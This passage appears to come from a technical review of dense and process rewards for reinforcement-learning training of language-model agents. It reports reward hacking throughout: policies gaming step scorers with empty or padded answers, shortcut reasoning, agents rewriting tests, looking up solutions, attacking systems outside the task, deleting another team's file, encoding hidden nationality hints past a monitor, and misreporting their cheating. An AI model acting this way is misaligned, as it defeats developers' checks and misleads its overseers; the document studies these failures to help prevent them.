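This approach requires less work from the task builder than TEV, since many software tasks already have tests. But the tests must report their results separately and cover enough of the work to show progress. An older set of about 15,000 tasks reported only pass or fail, so it couldn't provide this reward. For the new set, a model also screened out tasks with hidden requirements or weak tests.

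### Verifying every move

Yuan and colleagues use programs to score each action as the agent takes it. In Sudoku, a digit earns a reward if it matches the puzzle's only solution. In Minesweeper, a program calculates the probability that each hidden cell contains a mine, then rewards the agent for opening one of the safest cells or flagging a cell that is certain to contain one. In Tic-Tac-Toe, a search program simulates 10,000 continuations and rewards the move with the highest estimated value.

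They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in each game. The table gives the share of games it solved completely.

| Reward | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Outcome only | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| Change in value, from sampled continuations | 34.7% | 2.3% |
| Verified moves | 56.3% | 10.4% |

Verified moves did best in both games, but the outcome reward came much closer to them in Sudoku than in Minesweeper, even though each Sudoku puzzle had 40 blanks. With 128 attempts per group and the untrained success rates, under 1% of Sudoku groups would have no successful attempts, compared with about 37% of Minesweeper groups. Sampled continuations did worse than outcomes alone in both games. To save time, the researchers sampled them with the model's reasoning mode turned off, so the samples measured a weaker player's chances of success.

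The Tic-Tac-Toe ablation shows how much the checker's accuracy matters. Perfect play against a strong opponent gives an average return of 0. When moving first, the model scored −0.31 before training, −0.18 after training with outcome rewards, and −0.09 after training with rewards for verified moves. When the search program checking the moves used only 100 simulations per move, the trained model scored −0.48. The reward was just as dense, but it was wrong often enough to make the model play worse than it had without training.

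This method requires a program that can already solve the game or come close, so its main benefit has to come from skills that transfer to other tasks. Without further training, the Minesweeper agent's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 24.2% to 28.6%, compared with 26.2% after training with outcome rewards. On WebShop, all the agents stayed below 3%.

Most websites offer no such solver. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding et al., 2026) instead divides web tasks into milestones and has Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether the agent has reached them. Training with these milestone rewards raised a 12-billion-parameter model's success on WebArena-Lite from 6.4% to 43.0%. WebRL, the best earlier method for open models, reached 38.4%. Milestones are easier to write than a solver, but the reward again depends on a model's judgement.

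### When a denser reward is worth building

Dense rewards help most when success is rare. They made little difference to the travel agents, which already succeeded 7% to 20% of the time, but helped more in Minesweeper, where the agent began with a 0.8% success rate. A developer can estimate the success rate from a few hundred attempts before building a progress scorer. If most groups of attempts already contain a success, adding more varied tasks may be a better use of effort than building the scorer. If hardly any do, demonstrations or easier tasks can raise the success rate without changing the reward.

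Long tasks strengthen the case because they tend to lower the success rate and spread one result over more turns. Partial credit at the end, as in T1, distinguishes near misses from hopeless attempts but doesn't show which turns were useful. Rewards for changes in Φ or for verified moves do both.

The signal also has to follow the goal closely. For tasks with known answers, a developer can check this before training by scoring partly finished, finished and deliberately broken results. The score should rise as the work advances, fall when the agent destroys something useful, and reach its maximum only when the final check passes.

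## How agents exploit step scores and outcome checks

A developer who tests a step score on finished, half-finished and broken results can still miss its worst errors, because training leads the policy to produce results that nobody thought to test. Outcome checks have the same weakness, but agents can exploit them in different ways.

### Training on step scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a school math competition. They used a PRM as the only reward and tracked the share of correct answers separately.

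They tried two open PRMs. The first, from Skywork, estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. The second, from the Qwen team, looks for the first mistake, so they used its lowest step score.

With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the competition's 30 problems. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM gave this reply the maximum reward because it contains no mathematical mistake.

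The test was harsh because the policy could solve almost none of these problems, so it had little chance of raising its reward through better reasoning. An outcome reward might not have helped either, since most groups would have contained only failed attempts, and Tiwari and colleagues did not train a policy on outcomes for comparison. Their experiment shows that a PRM can give near-perfect scores even when the policy fails completely, but not how a stronger policy would behave on problems it could solve.

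### How much of the gain was style

The policy trained on Skywork's scores might have learned either better mathematics that still did not reach the right answer or wording that the PRM favours. To distinguish these possibilities, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

| Solutions | Average PRM score |
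|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395. Rewording the solutions lowered it by 0.169, or 43% of the gain, and Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it may not reflect better reasoning, because a reworded solution can keep a convincing structure or a string of impressive but irrelevant calculations.

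In a separate test with a larger Skywork PRM and the Qwen PRM, rewording ordinary solutions nearly always changed their scores by less than 0.1. Training uncovered exceptions, although tests of this kind would have suggested that style hardly affects these PRMs' scores.

The same PRMs penalised serious faults only lightly. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen PRM's score by just 0.07 on average, and inserting an unjustified assumption into a solution lowered the Skywork PRM's score by 0.15. The researchers also searched for text that would inflate the smaller Skywork PRM's scores. Adding 100 optimised tokens to flawed solutions raised its average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on new problems, but the same attack failed on the Qwen PRM.

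### Why summed step scores reward padding

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this kind of hacking to how training combines step scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the sum of the rewards that follow it. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, with the mistake in the last. The sum is 2.0. If the policy adds five filler steps that each score 0.95, the sum rises to 6.75 and the minimum stays at 0.2, although the solution is no better.

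One of their training examples shows a related problem. The PRM, which can give negative scores, scored a wrong solution with three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. Summing the scores gave the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave all six calculation steps negative credit. An update based on these credits makes planning more likely and calculation less likely, so the policy ends up planning without solving anything.

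Their method, PURE, credits each step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and gives later steps nothing. In practice it uses a smooth version, which replaces each score rᵢ with

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the results as usual. The lowest score gets nearly all the weight when T is small. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, the five filler steps raise the total in the example from 0.201 to only 0.203.

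Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the PRM's step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was about 30%, below the model's 39.5% before this training. The policy kept improving for more than 200 training steps when they used the minimum step score instead. The table gives the minimum version's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

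| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.5% | 38.6% | 39.5% |
| Answer check on every problem | 40.6% | 43.8% | 48.3% |
| PRM only | 40.3% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| PRM, plus an answer check on 10% of problems | 43.3% | 47.6% | 53.3% |

Training with the PRM alone worked about as well as training with a check on every answer, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH with roughly 30% as many training steps. Adding answer checks for about 800 of the problems gained another 2 to 4 points.

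The largest of these gains is less reliable than it looks because almost all of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The same model gained an average of 0.6 points on the other four benchmarks. The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, so they leave out any later decline.

### Why the minimum rewards empty answers

The Qwen PRM's collapse happened under a minimum rule, so taking the minimum is not a complete remedy. Cheng and colleagues also found that when the PRM was the only reward, every run with the minimum rule eventually went wrong, in one case at step 270. The policy began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing.

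They attribute this to the PRM scoring each step from only the text up to that point, so the score for a harmless opening doesn't reflect whether anything follows it. Using the minimum step score as the reward adds to the problem, because another step can lower the reward but never raise it. A serious attempt with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7 gets 0.7, while an attempt that stops after the first step gets 0.95. Under the same rule, a search agent could identify the architect of the Sydney Opera House, stop before finishing its task and still receive a high reward because none of its steps was wrong.

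Summing step scores favours padding, and taking their minimum favours stopping early. Rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success avoids both problems if that chance is estimated accurately, because filler steps don't change it and an agent that stops early misses the later gains.

It isn't clear why Cheng and colleagues' policy lasted much longer than the one that collapsed within 100 steps. Their policy was larger and was trained on easier problems, many of which it could solve, so solving them properly could also earn a high minimum step score. The PRMs and training settings also differed.

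The answer checks probably helped because an empty reply fails them. The policy has no obvious way to distinguish problems that have a reference answer from those that don't, so it does better by trying to solve them all. PRIME keeps retraining the PRM on the policy's latest attempts, which also requires answer checks.

Outcome checks can fail too. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, and training collapsed at step 365. The policy had begun to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and rewarding them ruined the policy within five updates. When the researchers gave such solutions zero reward, the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition detector missed.

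### Right answers without the work

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking only the answer, not the reasoning, encourages models to guess, make up their reasoning and misuse tools.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach the right answer to a science problem while skipping the step the problem was meant to test. In one case, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that the figure matched, and stopped without calculating the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%) to rule them out.

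Eleven models wrote 3,528 solutions to competition and expert-level problems, and a panel of two or three models checked each one for shortcuts. Among solutions with the right answer, the panel found shortcuts in 8.2% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 44.1% of those by GPT-4.1, with the other models in between. Shortcuts were more common on harder problems. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the panel flagged 2.2% for easy problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions.

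What counts as a shortcut is partly a matter of opinion. In one flagged solution, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It took the sixth root of the product to estimate their size and then tested nearby numbers. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, finding primes with the right product proves the answer, even if the examiner had a different method in mind.

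Compared with experts, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But with those error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts for any model whose true rate was below about 30%.

A prompt experiment gives firmer evidence that shortcuts inflate scores. When the strictest prompt banned shortcuts and let three of the models give up, their accuracy on about 1,000 attempts fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of problems they solved without a flagged shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

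Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome rewards taught the models to do this. Training would favour guessing over giving up, because only a guess can earn the reward. They did not train any models to test the idea, and their comparison of successive model versions doesn't support a simple form of it. The share of flagged solutions fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In Claude Opus it fell to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

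Checking the steps for errors would not solve the problem, because a guess followed by a correct calculation may contain no false statement. When the researchers tried a checker that looks for wrong steps, it flagged 85% of the shortcut solutions but also 53% of the sound ones.

### Agents that cheat on the task

An agent has more ways to exploit its reward than a model that only writes an answer, because it can act on the system that checks its work. If the reward depends on passing tests, the agent may be able to rewrite the tests, write code that returns the expected outputs without computing them, or find a finished solution online.

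Telling an agent that only the tests count may be enough to encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

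The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which require a model to find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the web for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not part of the task. One model, working on a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each.

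Cheating can account for a large part of a measured success rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on another set of cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. If these passes had been used as training rewards, more than a third would have reinforced cheating.

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company. In December 2026, it listed cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. He also explains that Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a test. For example, an agent that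 had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

These rates don't isolate the effect of outcome rewards, because developers train their models on many kinds of data and rewards, and often train them specifically not to cheat. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability. It concluded that training techniques substantially influence cheating, but its results don't show which techniques matter. Finding out would require training copies of one model with different rewards and giving them the same tests.

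### Rewarding an action only with approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave two copies of a model the same rewards and varied only whether a later reward could count towards an earlier action.

They were interested in exploits that take several steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. A coding agent might weaken a test on turn 5 and write code on turn 40 that passes only because of the change. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits turn 5 with the reward that arrives after turn 40. MONA doesn't. The two methods choose the action a in state s to maximise

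ordinary training: r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: r(s, a) + the overseer's approval of a

The overseer, which can be a person or a model, approves actions that look useful for the rest of the task, so the agent can still learn to plan ahead. But the agent learns only plans that make sense to the overseer in advance, and it gains nothing from setting up a trick the overseer wouldn't approve.

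In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge rewarded correct tests without considering whether they covered the task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. For a function that checks whether a number is prime, it could test only 7, 11 and 13, so a program that always returns "true" would pass. This model earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

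In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with the same figures, and it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality rarely detected these hints. With MONA, the model reached about the best score possible without that information, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

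The monitor probably did not cause the concealment here, because the results were similar when the researchers accidentally reversed its reward. But penalising a model for bad reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning instead of giving it up.

The third experiment took place on a small grid, where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, collecting the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box.

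One experiment suggests that MONA could bring back the exploits it is meant to prevent if its approval comes from PRMs trained on outcomes or sampled continuations. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer with a frozen model that finished the task from each summary, and they used the final reward as the approval. Hints about nationality returned because they improved the frozen model's decisions.

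Agents trained with MONA will normally earn less reward than those trained the ordinary way, even on tasks where the reward is accurate, because they can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a mistake. They consider MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and propose it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

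MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that need only one action. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test input and returns the stored answer. The overseer has to catch that, which is easier when each step is small. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they don't show how much performance an agent that takes 60 turns would lose with MONA.

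### Which exploits come sooner and which are easier to catch

In mathematics, policies usually exploit learned step scores sooner than answer checks. Training on PRM scores went wrong after 25 steps with summed scores, within 100 with the Qwen PRM, and after 270 in the best case. Training that rewards the model's own confidence also collapses early. By contrast, R1-Zero kept improving over 10,400 steps with rule-based rewards. These runs used different models and problems, and not every collapse is an exploit, since normalising a dense reward can also make training collapse. But Cheng and colleagues also found, within their own experiments, that training stayed stable for longer with answer checks than with the PRM alone.

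That order may not hold for agents. A mathematics model can't alter the answer key, but a coding agent may be able to edit its tests or look up the solution. In the first round, 33% of Vaid's agents cheated, so agents don't need hundreds of updates to discover these tricks. An outcome check with such a loophole could reward cheating from the first batch.

Exploits of step scores are easier to catch than exploits of outcome checks, as long as the developer has some correct answers. The PRM's reward rises while accuracy falls, and the outputs often look absurd. An agent that exploits the outcome check raises both its reward and its measured success rate, because they are the same number. In the MONA programming task, only the hidden tests revealed the difference between measured and actual success.

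Developers can also read the transcripts or have another model do so, but the agent's own account is unreliable. AISI found that when models were asked about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in terminal tasks so that a program can detect whenever an agent takes one. Developers could plant similar shortcuts in a few training tasks and watch for the first agent to use them, although this would miss any exploit they had not thought to plant.

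## How a small dense reward can take over training

A dense reward can ruin training even if its scores are accurate and its weight is tiny. When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ only in their dense rewards. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges those differences until they affect the update about as much as a real success would.

### Why a smaller weight doesn't help

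Suppose four attempts at a search task all fail, and a small bonus for promising searches gives them total rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0.01. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.0071, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. The first attempt gets nearly as much credit as the one correct answer to the Utzon question, which got +1.73.

| Total rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
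|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 | 0.0071 | +1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 |
| 0.002, 0.001, 0, 0.001 | 0.00071 | +1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 |
| 1.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 | 0.44 | +1.73, −0.57, −0.59, −0.57 |

In the second row the bonus is ten times smaller, and the advantages stay the same. To see why, let C be the reward that all the failed attempts share, sᵢ the dense score of attempt i, and λ the weight of the dense score. If s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the dense scores, then

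Aᵢ = [(C + λsᵢ) − (C + λs̄)] / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

The weight cancels unless it is so small that something else dominates the denominator, such as another penalty or the tiny constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero.

In the third row, the first attempt succeeds and the bonus hardly affects the advantages. A small weight therefore limits the bonus's influence in groups with a success, but not in groups where every attempt fails, which can be the majority on hard tasks. The weight still matters in groups with both successes and failures, which is consistent with ΔBelief-RL collapsing at a high weight but not at a low one.

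The enlarged differences should do little harm if the dense reward tracks real progress, as TEV's comparison with a hidden answer does. They are dangerous when an agent can raise the reward without getting closer to finishing the task.

### Agents that learned to be predictable

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied this failure in 74 preregistered training runs. The title refers to the puzzle of why agents that try to avoid surprise don't just stay in a dark room, where they can predict everything.

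Most of the runs used ALFWorld, the simulated household. At each turn the agent also predicted a few features of its next observation, such as where it would be and whether it would see any objects. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward for the turn was 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous turn. Completing the task earned 10. The changes sum to the difference between the final and starting scores, so the prediction reward could add or subtract at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, or 1% of the reward for success.

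| Model size | Success, outcome reward only | Success with prediction reward | First evaluation with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.9% | 0.0% | Step 30 |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 0.7% | Step 85 |
| 8 billion | 45.0% | 0.0% | Step 65 |

All eleven runs that kept this reward under GRPO's standard normalisation collapsed, including those with other weights and group sizes and those on WebShop. This count excludes runs in a synthetic puzzle environment, where the agents rarely succeeded to begin with.

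In ALFWorld, the agents' predictions became perfect as their success rate fell to zero. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous action. It made far fewer invalid actions, so a developer who tracked only prediction accuracy and invalid actions would have thought it was improving. The two larger models learned faster than usual for the first 20 to 25 steps, so a short trial would have looked encouraging.

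Wang explains the collapse as a feedback loop. Familiar places are easier to predict, so the agent stays near them and completes fewer tasks. More groups then contain only failures, which gives the prediction reward more influence. In the two runs that logged the share of all-fail groups, that share reached 100% as the success rate fell to zero. By then the predictions were perfect and their scores had stopped changing, so the agent could learn nothing from either reward.

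### Removing one cause at a time

The algebra implies that changing the dense reward's weight won't help. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in groups where every attempt failed were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, respectively, and the final success rate was 1% or less at every weight.

Other runs omitted the division by the standard deviation or the all-fail groups. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success on 140 ALFWorld games.

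| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 42.9% |
| With prediction reward | 0.7% |
| With prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 40.7% |
| With prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| Outcome reward only, no division by the standard deviation | 57.9% |

Either change prevented the collapse. Each figure comes from one run and has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the order of the last three rows means little. The table gives no evidence that the prediction reward helped, even when it did no harm.

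Other training algorithms gave the same pattern. GiGPO, which divided by each group's standard deviation, collapsed. PPO and RLOO don't divide by a group's standard deviation, and neither collapsed. REINFORCE++ didn't collapse either. It divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which successes on other tasks can keep large.

Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for the baseline in the same smaller tests, but it did not collapse. Amplified noise evidently slows learning, but success collapses completely only if the agent can also learn to raise the reward.

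That condition is not always enough. One run rewarded improvements in the prediction score and ignored declines, similar to how ΔBelief-RL clips its rewards. It ended at 32.1%, below the baseline but far from zero.

### Why potential-based shaping gives no protection

The prediction reward looks like potential-based shaping, with the prediction score as the potential. Proper shaping shifts every attempt's total equally, so if GRPO compared those totals, failed attempts would all get an advantage of zero.

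Ng and colleagues' theorem does not cover two features of Wang's reward. First, the potential is not reset to zero at the end of an attempt, so failed attempts can receive slightly different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences large. Second, the potential depends on the policy, which can raise it by moving to states that are easy to predict.

The program also compared individual turns instead of whole attempts. It pooled the rewards from every turn in the group's four attempts, up to 200 in all, and gave each turn an advantage based on its own reward. Even proper shaping would lose its guarantee under this method, because a later loss doesn't count against an earlier gain. For example, if the prediction score goes from 0.5 to 1.0 and back to 0.5, the two rewards, +0.05 and −0.05, cancel over the attempt, but the first turn still gets positive credit.

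Pooling also allows much larger advantages. In a set of n numbers, none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 1.5 for four attempts and about 14 for 200 turns, so the advantages of 7 to 9 in the weight tests would have been impossible with four whole attempts.

Other training programs may not pool turn rewards across the group, though the practice isn't unusual. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* does it too, and *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) cites six works for a form of GRPO that repeats an attempt's reward for every turn before normalising. A program that compares whole attempts would still cancel the weight, but the advantages would be smaller.

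The study has other limits. It has a single author, and it tested one design of prediction signal on one family of models, with a quarter of the usual training budget for ALFWorld. Most versions ran only once, though the collapse is too large and consistent to be chance. Rewards for belief change or verified progress could behave differently.

### Meaningless targets that helped just as much

Wang also tried training the model to predict the next observation without rewarding its predictions. These runs added an auxiliary loss to the usual GRPO update, which trained the model on the correct description of the next observation, as in ordinary language-model training. Control runs replaced the correct descriptions with meaningless ones. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's success on ALFWorld. Runs in the same column share a random seed, and a dash means no comparable result is available.

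| Extra text to learn | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Correct descriptions | 68.6% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| Descriptions from other turns | 81.4% | 67.9% | – |
| Random words in the right format | 87.1% | – | – |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% | – | – |

The meaningless targets matched or beat the correct ones. Extra passes over the same data without any new text gave 48.6%, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Adding random noise to the updates didn't help either. Wang concludes that practising on new text, regardless of its content, acts as a regulariser that keeps the policy from narrowing too quickly during training.

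The gain was unreliable. On WebShop, one run with correct descriptions ended 3 points above the baseline and another ended 14 points below it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs with correct descriptions at full weight collapsed, while the third reached 85.0%. A run with shuffled descriptions reached 79.3%.

This experiment shows that beating an outcome-only baseline is weak evidence that the information in a dense signal helped. It doesn't show that the gains from methods such as TRACE aren't real, since those methods use their signals as rewards. Researchers could run a similar control for step rewards by shuffling the scores among an attempt's turns. If the agent improved as much with shuffled scores as with the original ones, better credit assignment would not be the reason for the improvement.

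A dense reward can also appear to help because its training run used more compute. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared outcome rewards with step rewards from sampled continuations on mathematics problems. After equal numbers of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 1.5 points higher with step rewards than with outcome rewards. With equal training time it scored 7.8 points lower, and with equal numbers of generated tokens 14.3 points lower, because the continuations used 91% of the tokens. Belief-change rewards avoid most of this extra generation, but they should also be compared with outcome rewards at equal training time and equal token counts.

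### A filter that lets the failures through

Many training programs discard groups whose attempts all got the same result and sample new tasks to replace them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, introduced this filter. Yu (2026) shows in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* that this filter can fail if it compares total rewards instead of outcomes, and calls the resulting credit "phantom advantages".

Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with the reward

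r = outcome − 0.3 · min(length / 512, 1)

where length is the number of characters. Among wrong answers, the shortest gets the highest reward. The lengths differ, so the total rewards in an all-fail group differ too, and a filter that looks for equal totals keeps the group.

| Groups discarded | Accuracy after 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0% |
| Those with equal total rewards | 4.0% |
| Those with equal outcomes | 75.4% |

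The model started at about 71.5%, and each figure is an average of four runs. In the collapsed runs, answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. This reward applies to a whole answer, and Yu compared five answers per problem. Collapse can therefore happen without pooling turns as the Dark Room study did.

In a test with DAPO's official training code that changed only the filter setting, accuracy ended at 16.0% when the filter used the total reward and 76.3% when it used correctness. The total-reward filter kept so many groups that the program never had to sample replacements, while the correctness filter required them in 29 of 40 steps. DAPO's published settings use correctness, but a developer who switches to the total reward gets no error message.

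The type of dense reward also mattered. In single runs, neither a reward for longer wrong answers nor one for correct formatting caused a collapse within 40 steps. A long or neatly formatted reply can still contain a solution, which a very short reply has no room for.

### A coding agent that kept busy

Verma's practitioner book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem in a 14-billion-parameter model trained to fix real software bugs. With only a pass/fail reward, training collapsed within about 30 steps and the outputs shrank to about four tokens.

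Later versions added small rewards for activity, such as running commands and changing files. Failed attempts now received different rewards from one another, so GRPO had something to learn from. The last version stayed stable for 146 steps, but the agent learned to earn the activity rewards rather than solve the tasks. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the average reward was slightly lower at the end than at step 16.

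Verma blames rewards that measured activity instead of repair. This explanation is consistent with the low success rate, which makes groups where every attempt fails common. But the last version also changed the learning rate and other settings, so the activity rewards may not be the only reason the run stayed stable. No run isolated the effect of normalisation.

### What to change

Removing the division by the standard deviation has the most direct support. It prevented the collapse in Wang's experiments on ALFWorld and WebShop, and in Yu's experiments with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Without the division, the four failed attempts at the start of this section would have advantages of +0.01, 0, −0.01 and 0, and a smaller weight would shrink them further.

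Removing the division can cause trouble when rewards have different scales. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Without the division, none of the model's outputs had the right format, compared with 76.3% under ordinary GRPO. This may be partly because the reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward ranged only from 0 to 1.

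Discarding all-fail groups also works if the filter uses the real outcome, but in Wang's run it removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. It also loses the dense signal in those groups, where it is most needed.

Giving the extra reward only to successful attempts has the same drawback, though it suits secondary goals such as brevity. When Liu and colleagues rewarded short answers only if they were correct, accuracy on competition problems rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO. But this restriction doesn't always prevent collapse. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that one of the two runs that applied a length term only to correct answers collapsed. All three runs that also applied it to wrong answers collapsed, even with a weight of 0.01. The cause of these collapses remains uncertain because the printed formula penalises short wrong answers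 the most, while the researchers assume in their explanation that long ones lose most.

Penalising failure can help in groups that mix successes and failures, but not in all-fail groups, because subtracting the mean removes any penalty that all the attempts share. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes a phone-app agent that got 1 point for each approved step and 10 for finishing. A failed attempt with 20 approved steps would outscore a success that took three steps. The developers changed the reward so that wrong actions and failed attempts lost points.

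Another option is to normalise the outcome and the dense reward separately and then add them:

A = A_outcome + w · A_dense

In the all-fail example, A_outcome is zero for every attempt, so with w = 0.1 the combined advantages are +0.14, 0, −0.14 and 0. The weight only has this effect if it is applied after normalisation. The formula in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) adds the two parts without a weight, which leaves the dense part at full size. Even with a weight, trivial differences between failed attempts get the same credit as substantial ones.

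Normalising each reward separately has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues used it to raise average tool-calling accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.2% to 40.9% with a larger one, over five runs each. In Wang's experiments, it prevented the collapse, but two runs ended at 27.9% and 32.1%, while their baselines reached 42.9% and 40.7%. Verma tried four versions with a search agent and none beat a single combined reward, though one ran out of memory. When Singh and colleagues normalised their step reward separately, accuracy was within 3 points of outcome-only training with step-reward weights from 0.25 to 1, but 12.4 points lower with a weight of 5.

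Any of these changes has to come early. Wang removed the division from a run that had already collapsed, and the agent failed every task in the next 11 evaluations. Phasing out the prediction reward while the agent was still improving prevented the collapse, and success ended at 40.1%, but a slower phase-out came too late. The combination of falling randomness in the agent's outputs, near-perfect predictions and attempts that ran to the turn limit appeared 13 to 73 steps before collapse in the three runs where it was tested as a warning sign.

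## Which dense signals rank actions correctly

Most of the evidence for dense signals comes from training agents with different rewards and crediting the reward of whichever agent succeeds more often. But the algorithm, normalisation and tuning usually differ along with the signal, and they can also affect the results. For example, Wang's prediction reward ruined training only when normalisation included dividing by the standard deviation, and most of LOTAPO's lead over IGPO depended on the sign check.

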